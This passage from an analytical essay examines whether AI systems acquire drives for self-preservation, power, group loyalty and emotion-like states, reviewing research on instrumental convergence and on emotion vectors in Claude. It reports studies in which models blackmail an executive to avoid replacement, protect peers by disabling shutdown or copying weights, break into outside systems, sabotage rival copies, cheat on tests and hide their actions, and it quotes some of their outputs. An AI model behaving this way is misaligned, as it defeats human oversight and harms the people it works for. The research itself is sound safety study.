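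Thorstad also asks what would happen if we replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. With ten such states and three outside, an agent with random values would prefer Dreamland 10 times in 13. A sensible agent would probably regard the Dreamland states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict its choice from the number of states. We have to count only the differences that matter for the agent's goal. For a coding agent, many differences between states of the outside world matter, and hardly any between states of being off. It may well have a reason to stay on, but we infer that from its goal rather than from the number of states.

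An AI might not pursue power even if power would help it. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. And an AI that sought some power might not seek enough to disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. As evidence that language models have such scruples, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence of how it would act as an agent with a task to finish.

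### How much the argument predicts

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But Gallow finds that in many simple cases such an AI is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted. It also tends to choose acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose it must take exactly one of four prizes, offered on successive days. Three of its four possible plans begin by waiting, so if it can stick to a plan, it has a three in four chance of waiting on the first day.

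This agrees with the shutdown example, but having more choices isn't the same as having more resources. If an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources will delay it. Gallow also finds a tendency to choose acts that leave less to chance. This tendency could even favour shutdown, since the consequences of keeping a new and disruptive AI running may be harder to foresee.

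Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He argues that an AI that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, and also has other options, so an AI with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

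But we often can't say which of two positions gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an AI can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one to 50%, leaving the rest at about 17% each. An AI that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first position, because it can then avoid that outcome for certain. An AI that likes only one should choose the second, which gives it a 50% chance of getting it instead of 33%. So we need to know something about the AI's goals to predict its choice.

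Tarsney makes an exception for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would serve nearly any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless pursuing it had serious downsides or they already expected to do very well without it. The argument gives much less reason to expect an AI with many rivals to seek power, because doing so is risky and closes off other options. Present AI systems mostly have many rivals, so instrumental convergence is a better reason to worry about giving one system overwhelming power than to expect every coding agent to seek it.

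### Bounded tasks and limited search

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of its crew when they plan to disconnect it. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry writes that HAL seems plausible because we project onto it the persistent goals of an evolved creature. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks good moves, and it doesn't resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry argues that developers should give AI systems conditional, time-limited goals that apply only while the system is running and that new instructions always override.

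Omohundro and Boudry both use chess as an example, but they describe different machines. Boudry's is a chess program, which can't take its power plug into account because the plug isn't on the board. Omohundro's is a robot whose goal is for games to take place in the real world, and its model of the world includes its plug. An agent that looks after a company's servers is more like the robot, because dealing with interruptions is part of its job.

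Boudry's proposal should still help, because an agent that has to sort a mailbox by five o'clock has no reason to keep running after five. But it is difficult to make sure that the agent has the limited goal its developers intended. Boudry suggests setting the reward to zero if an agent resists shutdown, but this penalizes only the resistance that graders notice. Companies also want agents for long projects, and an agent with a month's work has a reason to keep running for a month.

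Heylighen objects that no real agent could do the calculations that the argument for instrumental convergence assumes. The number of possible outcomes grows so quickly as more variables interact that no computer could work out which action best serves a goal in the open world. Heylighen concludes that this rules out instrumental convergence, and that language models cope with the open world only because they have absorbed a sense of what is relevant from human text.

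This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI that finds the best of all possible plans. But noticing that shutdown would interrupt a task takes a single step, and people often make similar inferences without examining every alternative. If models learn what is relevant from human text, they will also learn that money, allies and staying alive are useful for many purposes. Limited search might lead an AI to overlook an odd way of gaining power, but the AI is unlikely to overlook the obvious ones.

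### Resources, shutdown and rank

An AI could gather resources, avoid shutdown or seek rank over others without doing the other two. A research agent might rent far more servers than it needs and then shut down without resisting. Another might resist shutdown while using hardly any computing power. Neither would need to seek rank over others.

People find resource acquisition, self-preservation and dominance hard to separate because human motives combine them. Bostrom notes that people use much of their wealth to gain status, friends and mates. An AI without a social life would lack those reasons to gather resources, but it could still want energy and computing power to carry out its plans.

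Power over others is also different from power to get things done. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each can get any topping without overruling the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI may then try to disempower people, but only because they obstruct its goals, and we should expect it to stop if they no longer do.

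Dominance in animals solves the more specific problem of settling repeated contests within a group. Suppose two animals meet 20 times over a piece of food worth 1 to either of them, and each fight does 0.4 of harm to each animal. If the weaker animal would win only a tenth of the fights, fighting every time would bring it 2 in food and 8 in harm. It does better to give way after losing once. The stronger animal benefits too, since it gets nearly all the food without fighting for it. Once others give way to animals of high rank, rank brings food and mates, and selection can favour animals that want rank for its own sake.

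This works only if the same individuals keep meeting, can recognise each other or read signs of rank, and compete for things they can't easily share. Orangutans, which Zador and LeCun cited as clever animals that show little dominance, live mostly alone and so have fewer such contests.

Ordinary training meets none of these conditions, because a network has no rivals to outrank. Training agents against each other in games comes closer to meeting them, but an agent that plays thousands of separate matches against unfamiliar opponents, or copies of itself, gains nothing from a reputation, because winning one match doesn't make the next opponent yield.

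The closest match would be a lasting group of agents that remember one another and compete repeatedly for limited computing time. If training rewarded each agent for its own share, threats and deference could both increase that share, and something like rank might develop. Developers could prevent much of this by allocating the computing time themselves, because an agent would then gain nothing by intimidating a rival.

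In the Human Progress essay, Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that women are a highly intelligent form of life that didn't turn into ruthless conquistadors. The joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire to conquer, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which would take people's resources to play more chess and would have no interest in ruling them.

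A language model could also learn a desire for high rank from human text, in which case we would expect that desire to vary with the character the model was playing.

### Blackmail and poison

The best-known test of self-preservation in language models is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which covered 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. In one version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, while the executive was taking the company in a different direction. In that version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

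In another version, the replacement system had the same goals, which removed the conflict. This resembles the persistence test in which another system finishes moving the database. Most models blackmailed less often in this version, which suggests that they had been acting partly to protect their assigned goal. But models from nearly all the developers still blackmailed sometimes, which the goal doesn't easily explain. In a related scenario where models could leak confidential documents to another company, none did so when their own company's plans matched their goals.

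In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry calls the blackmail scenario "ludicrous and ham-fisted". Every detail pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the model's replacement as if a friend were about to die. He thinks the model was just continuing a story of office intrigue the way such stories usually go.

One of Anthropic's results makes it less likely that Claude Opus 4 was only playing out a story. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed at least as often when it recognised the story as artificial. But training may have taught the model to behave especially well when it suspects a test, which could also explain the difference. Boudry accepts that role-play can be dangerous, and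 says this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

Human text is therefore a plausible source of the blackmail that remained when the replacement shared the model's goals. Nothing in the study indicates that training had rewarded blackmail, so the study offers little support for the view that selection produced it. The 16 models also do not count as 16 independent cases.

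In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world where agents used energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and the researchers had not programmed them to try to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates in the strongest models rose above 80%. This looks more like competition for resources than a desire for rank, because an agent that wanted to dominate others would also have had a reason to do so when energy was plentiful.

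Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. All complied when the route was safe, but only 33% did when it crossed a lethal poison zone. An agent that cared only about the treasure should have tried to cross if it had any chance of getting through, so survival may have mattered more than the task to at least some agents. The simulation can't have selected for this caution, because dying didn't change the models' weights. The researchers attribute the caution to pretraining.

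Much of the agents' caution may have come from the words "death" and "poison", since people in stories usually avoid both. Researchers could check by keeping the rules the same and describing the zone as squares that remove a piece from the board. If the agents avoided those squares just as often, they would probably be responding to the consequences of removal. If most of them entered the squares, their earlier caution would have come from what people write about dying.

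## In-group loyalty and other group behaviour

People favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has just invented the groups. Psychologists distinguish in-group favouritism, which is helping insiders more than outsiders, from out-group prejudice, which is a negative attitude to outsiders. Either would matter in AI systems. Developers often use one model to check another, and Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) point out in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that the check fails if the two models side with each other.

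### How favouring one's own can evolve

The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who also modelled the wasps' sex ratios, worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that makes animals give up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more will spread, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. The same help given to a first cousin would make the gene rarer.

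Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Suppose each favour gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, and an animal helps its partner until the partner fails to return a favour. A cheat gains b once and nothing afterwards, so cheating leaves it worse off if the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b. This kind of reciprocity favours reliable partners, whatever group they belong to. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) describes favouritism towards a group as harder to explain because it isn't easily stable. It can persist if people apply a double standard in which helping an insider earns a good reputation and helping an outsider earns a bad one.

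Competition between groups is a third route. In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated people who could be generous to their own group, hostile to other groups, both or neither. Each trait was a disadvantage alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many hostile altruists, the people who had both traits, won wars. Suppose hostile altruists make up 60% of one group and 20% of another of equal size, and leave 5% fewer offspring than their neighbours. After one generation, their share of the first group falls to 59%. But if that group then wins a war and replaces the other, hostile altruists rise from 40% to 59% of the whole population.

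### Simulated prejudice

Favouritism requires very little intelligence. In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents that lived on a grid and came in four colours. The agents had no memory. Each had one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help the rest. An agent's chance of reproducing was initially 12%. Helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring appeared next to their parents and usually inherited their colour and rules. From a random start, agents that helped only their own colour grew to about three-quarters of the population.

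Agents that helped everyone did well at first but lost ground as the grid filled up. Later work with the same model traced the cooperation mainly to offspring living near their parents, rather than to the colours. An agent's neighbours were often its relatives, so helping them tended to spread the helper's own rules, as Hamilton's rule requires. Colour mattered where two families met, because it let agents refuse help to strangers.

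*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) describes a simulation in which prejudice spreads by imitation. In each generation, 100 agents played 5,000 games in which one agent could give up 0.7 so that another gained 1. The rule that came to dominate was to give only to agents whose reputation was at least as good as one's own. Prejudiced agents marked down the reputations of outsiders. For example, an agent with a reputation of 3 and a prejudice of 0.5 would treat an outsider's reputation of 4 as a 2 and refuse to give. Its own group considered the refusal justified, so its reputation there didn't suffer.

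The agents started without prejudice, but small random changes introduced it. After each generation, some agents copied the strategy of another, usually a successful one. Prejudice spread within 10,000 generations because prejudiced agents avoided giving to outsiders who might never give back. It stayed low when nine in ten games were with outsiders, since an agent then needed a good reputation outside its group. It also fell when agents copied from the whole population instead of mainly from insiders.

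These models have different requirements, and AI development meets some of them much more often than others:

| Requirement | Where AI development meets it |
|---|---|
| Helping others spreads the helper's own traits | When developers score agents as a team or choose between whole models by how their copies work together |
| The same partners meet repeatedly | Among long-running agents that remember one another, but not when every task starts afresh |
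| Visible markers of group membership | Almost everywhere, through model names and writing style |
| Agents copy the successful | When agents reuse each other's notes, or companies imitate models that sell |
| Groups compete | In team games, and perhaps between companies that use teams of agents |

Markers of group membership are the easiest requirement to meet, but training won't reinforce treating one's own kind better unless doing so improves the score. Bostrom's social alien would have evolved loyalty because its species lived in groups, but most training runs contain no group.

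### Copies of one model

Whether copies of a model become loyal to one another depends on how developers train them, even though the copies have the same weights and Hamilton's rule might therefore seem to predict extreme loyalty. In reinforcement learning, a copy's score strengthens the actions that copy took. Suppose one copy gives up time worth c to find information worth b to another. If developers score the copies separately, the helper's update reflects only the loss of c, while the gain of b strengthens whatever the recipient did. Training then makes helping less likely.

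The quantity that takes the place of relatedness is how much the recipient's gain counts in the helper's score, relative to the helper's own loss. If we call it s, training favours helping when

sb > c

The value of s depends on how developers score models, not on how alike the models are. It is 0 for copies scored separately and 1 for two quite different models that share one team score. OpenAI used an intermediate arrangement when it trained five agents to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" blended each agent's own reward with the team's average. With the setting halfway, an agent's score contained 0.6 of its own reward and 0.1 of each teammate's, so s was 1/6. Helping a teammate therefore raised an agent's score only if the teammate gained more than six times the reward the agent gave up.

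Floreano's identical robots evolved to help one another, even when the researchers bred from the best individuals. The researchers were comparing many genomes, each shared by a whole colony, and robots scored higher when their genome led them to help each other. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares different actions taken by one set of weights, and similarity between copies plays no such role. A company that tests two finished models by running a team of each is doing something closer to the robot experiment. If the copies of one model cooperate better, the company may well keep that model.

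Copies might also cooperate because they reason that a copy will probably make the same choice they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains little evidence of this. In a repeated game where all players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, the agents' similarity led them to adopt the same strategy, and they then all cheated at the same time.

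Anthropic tested loyalty more directly in a second experiment, in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some models eventually made peace, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. These truces usually came after the copies recognised that their instructions conflicted, which suggests that their goals affected their behaviour more than their shared weights did.

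### Us and them in language models

Human text could give a model group loyalties that its training never rewarded. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the base models, and some models trained to follow instructions, wrote favourably about "we" and unfavourably about "they", to about the same degree as people. Choosing the training text carefully and training models to follow instructions both reduced the bias.

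This is good evidence that models learn the human habit, but the "we" in those sentences usually refers to people. A model that writes warmly about one nation and coldly about another hasn't sided with AI systems against humans. To predict whether it would, we would need to know which group its usual character belongs to. The assistant that wrote of "our ancestors" seems to have counted itself as human.

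*AI AI Bias* (2024), an early version of a study that Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, raised the possibility that models favour AIs over humans. Five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges did so 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warned of discrimination "against humans in general".

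A shared taste for a certain style would lead models to favour AI-written text without any loyalty to one another, though the effect on human sellers could be serious whatever the cause. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether each model preferred its own writing. For products, a model chose its own text over the human's 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human's 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could be chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, so any preference for a model's own prose was much weaker than the general preference for AI writing.

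Telling a model which system it is dealing with has a larger effect. Cassel and colleagues did this in experiments that gave five models chances to help another AI agent, for example by comforting a subagent after an abusive code review or by giving up places in a queue for computing time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than others, but Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over the experiments, the difference between how a model treated its own family and how it treated the rest was as large as 13 percentage points.

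Grok did not favour Grok, which suggests that likeness alone doesn't produce loyalty. Cassel and colleagues say they don't know the cause. The labels may have marked an in-group for some models, or Claude may have had more reason to trust an agent that reasons as it does. The cause might also be what people write about each model, since Gemini was treated best overall and Grok worst.

### Protecting other models

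In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, eight models acted to save another model from being shut down, though nobody had asked them to. The experimenters told them only about their past dealings with that model. Some models introduced deliberate errors into their answers, disabled the shutdown process or copied the other model's weights elsewhere, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, which simple reciprocity wouldn't predict.

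Fortune (2026) reports three explanations from the researchers. The models may have learned from human text to protect others, they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or they may feel "something resembling AI solidarity". Only the last is in-group loyalty, which requires a model to treat its own kind better than outsiders. Researchers could test this by threatening something else of similar value, such as a stranger's only copy of a novel. If the models broke their instructions just as often to save the novel, solidarity would not be needed to explain their behaviour.

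Selection is a more plausible explanation for an incident that became public in 2026. OpenAI had given agents separate cybersecurity tasks, but i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that they found ways to communicate, set up a message board and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others. One doubted whether an experiment was worth the rest of its running time, but went ahead after other agents repeatedly urged it to.

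The sociologist Or Rubin offered i24NEWS three possible reasons: training had made the agents agreeable, they had read many stories of self-sacrifice, or training had rewarded them for a group's success. The agents' behaviour could help distinguish these reasons. An agreeable agent should give in to pressure even when its sacrifice is useless, whereas one trained on group rewards should respond to how much the group stands to gain. OpenAI has said it trains agents to work together, and attributed earlier unauthorised collaboration to that training. If that training taught the agents to help, they may have kept the habit in a test that scored each of them alone, much as people still like sugar where food is plentiful.

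Cassel and colleagues mention another reading, in which each agent regarded the whole swarm as itself. An agent that gave up its own score would then be no more altruistic than a person who gives up an evening to make their own next day easier.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Groups can also behave worse than their members without any hostility to outsiders. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. Each agent or team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points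 lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and controlling for those three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for a second task, recommending news articles, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

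Incentives alone can produce the same pattern. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of n agents gains b if at least one of them acts, and whoever acts pays c. If all of them are equally likely to act, the situation is stable only when acting and waiting are equally good for each. That happens when the chance that all the others wait is c/b, so each agent waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is then

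(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting uses up a quarter of the benefit, a lone agent always acts. With two agents, the chance that nobody acts is 6%, and with ten it is 21%. Adding agents makes inaction more likely because each one relies more on the others.

This calculation assumes that the agents decide independently, which copies may not do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In the example with ten agents, each waits 86% of the time. If ten copies waited just as often but always made the same choice, the chance that nobody acts would rise from 21% to 86%. An agent that understood this would have a good reason to act, since its choice would in effect decide what all the copies do.

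Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help the sepsis teams. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The volunteer's dilemma would predict that naming one person works better than urging everyone. But Srinivasan and colleagues also note that agents learn to stay within their instructions, so an agent told to write one module might ignore a fault elsewhere for that reason alone. Putting it in charge changes both its incentives and its instructions. To separate the two effects, researchers could leave an agent's assignment unchanged and tell it only that nobody else will check the finished program. An agent that had been relying on its teammates should then act on the fault, while one that was keeping to its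 assignment should still ignore it.

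## Emotions: what they do and whether trained agents have counterparts

Fear turns a person's attention from less urgent matters to a threat. If fear evolved partly to do this, an AI that needs to shift its attention in the same way might develop something like fear, even if its mind is otherwise quite unlike ours. Such a state would be a **functional emotion**, meaning an internal state that steers behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the AI feels anything. Researchers have proposed several functions for emotion, some of which are much more useful to an AI than others.

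### Emotions as interrupts

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967) started from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. They deal with most of their needs by finishing one task before starting the next. This fails when a need can't wait, for instance when someone throws a stone at them. A mind therefore needs a process that monitors for urgent needs while other work continues, and that can interrupt the current plan. Simon identified this interrupt process with much of what we call emotion.

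The theory explains why emotion tends to fade with skill. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced one can ride and talk. It also explains why other people upset us so much, because they are the least predictable part of our surroundings. An alarm that continues for too long interrupts the response to it, and behaviour becomes disorganised. Gemini's panic while playing Pokémon looks a little like this, but the game mostly waits for the player's next move, so the model had no urgent need for an interrupt.

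Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions arise when one motive disturbs the processes that another has started. Sloman (1990) later summarized the argument in *Emotions*, writing that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives needs mechanisms that "incidentally" can generate emotional states, so the emotions themselves may be by-products. Sloman thought that nausea would require a body or a simulation of one, but that a nearly disembodied mind could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

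Both arguments depend on the agent having competing motives, limited capacity and an environment that changes whether or not it acts, but not on it having a body. Many AI agents don't meet the third condition, because nothing happens in their environments between one action and the next. An agent that keeps a hospital's computers running is in a position more like ours, because new problems can arise while it is dealing with others.

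Extra computing power would help that agent, since developers could run a second model to watch for trouble, but it wouldn't remove the problem completely. Simon points out that parallel processes that depend on each other need a coordinator, which has to work in sequence. For example, two models can't each decide separately whether to restart the same server.

We can expect capable agents to have some way of dropping a plan in an emergency, but it needn't be as elaborate as human fear. EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, broke off what it was doing when a new syllable appeared.

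### Coordination, credibility and mood

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that emotions coordinate many processes that would otherwise interfere with one another. For example, someone who suspects that a stranger is following them at night listens for faint sounds, forgets their hunger, thinks of places to hide and gets ready to run. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) similarly treat narrowed attention and faster decisions as part of fear, not consequences of it.

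An agent with a long-term memory, a planner and a dozen subagents has much more to coordinate than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. A security breach might require all of those parts to change what they are doing. Extra processing power could make coordination harder, because it allows more processes to run and to conflict. A shared alert might be enough to coordinate them, though, and an agent without a body has no heartbeat or muscles to coordinate as well.

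In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed a different function for emotions, which is to make threats and promises believable. In one of his examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief can safely take it if the owner cares only about money, but will probably leave it alone if the owner is known to have a temper, so the owner never has to go to court. Guilt can make promises believable in the same way, because others expect a person who feels guilt to keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it.

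An AI that negotiates faces this problem too, and more computing power won't solve it, because the thief already expects the owner to calculate correctly and stay at home. But anger works as a threat only if it is hard to fake, and a chatbot can easily write an angry sentence. An AI also has alternatives that people lack. For example, its developers could publish a rule that it always follows and let others inspect the code that enforces it. So an AI may well need to be credible, but it seems unlikely to become credible through emotion.

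The neuroscientist Eran Eldar and colleagues proposed in 2016 that mood tracks whether things are improving. In a simple version, mood m changes after each outcome by

m_new = m + η(δ − m)

where δ is how much better the outcome was than expected, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly mood responds. Suppose an animal in a neutral mood finds one more fruit than it expected on each of three trees. If η is 0.5, its mood rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If a good mood makes it expect more from trees it hasn't visited yet, it will adapt faster in spring, when fruit is becoming more plentiful everywhere.

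Of the jobs emotions do, tracking whether things are going better than expected transfers to AI most easily. A program that trades shares could use a running estimate of this without having a body. With enough data and computing power, it could model why things are improving, but a single number can stand in for that model and needs less of both. A deployed language model usually can't update its weights, so it would have to keep the estimate in its text or its temporary internal activity.

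### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for functional emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics. Then they ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity.

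To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the activity over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average over all the emotions. Finally, they removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, so that the vector would reflect the emotion more than the style or layout of the stories.

The vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the reported dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number had changed.

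To test whether the vectors are related to preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

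A correlation could arise simply because the model associates pleasant words with good deeds, so the researchers also steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its internal activity while it ran. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to shift it the most.

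This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices. It is less clear that they affect how strongly the model is motivated to do an activity, because steering may instead change how the model interprets the activity. Similarly, a person who read "format data into tables" while feeling blissful might imagine a more pleasant task.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's grief, and afterwards they may represent Claude's own reactions again. The emotion in a reply correlated more strongly with the vectors' activity just before the reply (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

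A human emotion has to last because the event that caused it is soon over. A language model can look back at the text that described the event, so it may not need to carry a mood forward. The model does keep some emotional context this way. When a user said that their marriage had been going badly and then described an anniversary party, the model's later layers represented the party as less happy than when the user said the marriage was going well, even though the party description was identical. But the study did not find Eldar's kind of mood, which sums up many outcomes in one persistent number.

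### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the third part of the study, which examined misbehaviour. In the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's 2025 tests, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Its "desperate" vector spiked as it reasoned about how little time remained and decided on blackmail.

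Goldenberg and Gross report that steering the model toward desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. When the researchers subtracted "calm", one response read, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost its hesitation. People behave in both ways, and it is hard to see why a planner that had simply reasoned that blackmail was useful would give up its leverage when angry.

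The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. When the researchers suppressed calm, the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have missed the state driving the behaviour.

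### Emotions or situations

To explain these results, Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may instead represent situations, such as being an agent that is running out of options, and continue the text to suit them. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would also capture the situations. If so, steering with that vector would work only to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together.

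Peiris draws partly on Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors made that model more likely to take destructive actions, and negative ones made it stop and think. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both simply put the model in a situation that calls for care.

Another of Peiris's examples is less convincing. Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, and its desperation rose until it settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are also often delighted with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

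Peiris proposes a test that could separate the two readings. In some episodes Mythos Preview hid what it had done, and researchers found that its internal features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. The test is whether its emotion vectors were active too. If they were not, developers who monitored only for desperation would miss a model that calmly hid its actions. The two readings are still largely similar for predicting motives, because on both the model learned from human text what desperate people do.

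Goldenberg and Gross instead object that a functional emotion has to reorganise processing, as fear does, and that Claude's vectors only change what it writes. They note that each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. That is true of a single token, but a model can use more or fewer tokens to think before it acts, and the Mythos Preview results suggest that emotion vectors affect how many it uses. Goldenberg and Gross also require the change to last through a whole episode. That requirement is harder to meet, given what Sofroniew and colleagues found about persistence.

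### Open models

Several groups have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. The arrangement of the vectors is the easiest part to reproduce. In Claude, the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a base version of Google's Gemma 2. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two other models.

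The second direction in Claude matches how intense or excited an emotion is, but this result is less robust. Hollowell got a similar correlation but didn't count it as a replication, because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers. In van der Ben and colleagues' models, the correlation depended on which AI had written the stories. It peaked at no more than 0.21 with one set of stories and at as much as 0.45 with the other.

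None of this shows that the vectors influence behaviour, since neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered their models. *Gemotions*, an independent project, did repeat the blackmail experiment on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The results were in the expected order:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Less calm | 91% |
| More desperation | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| More calm | 82% |

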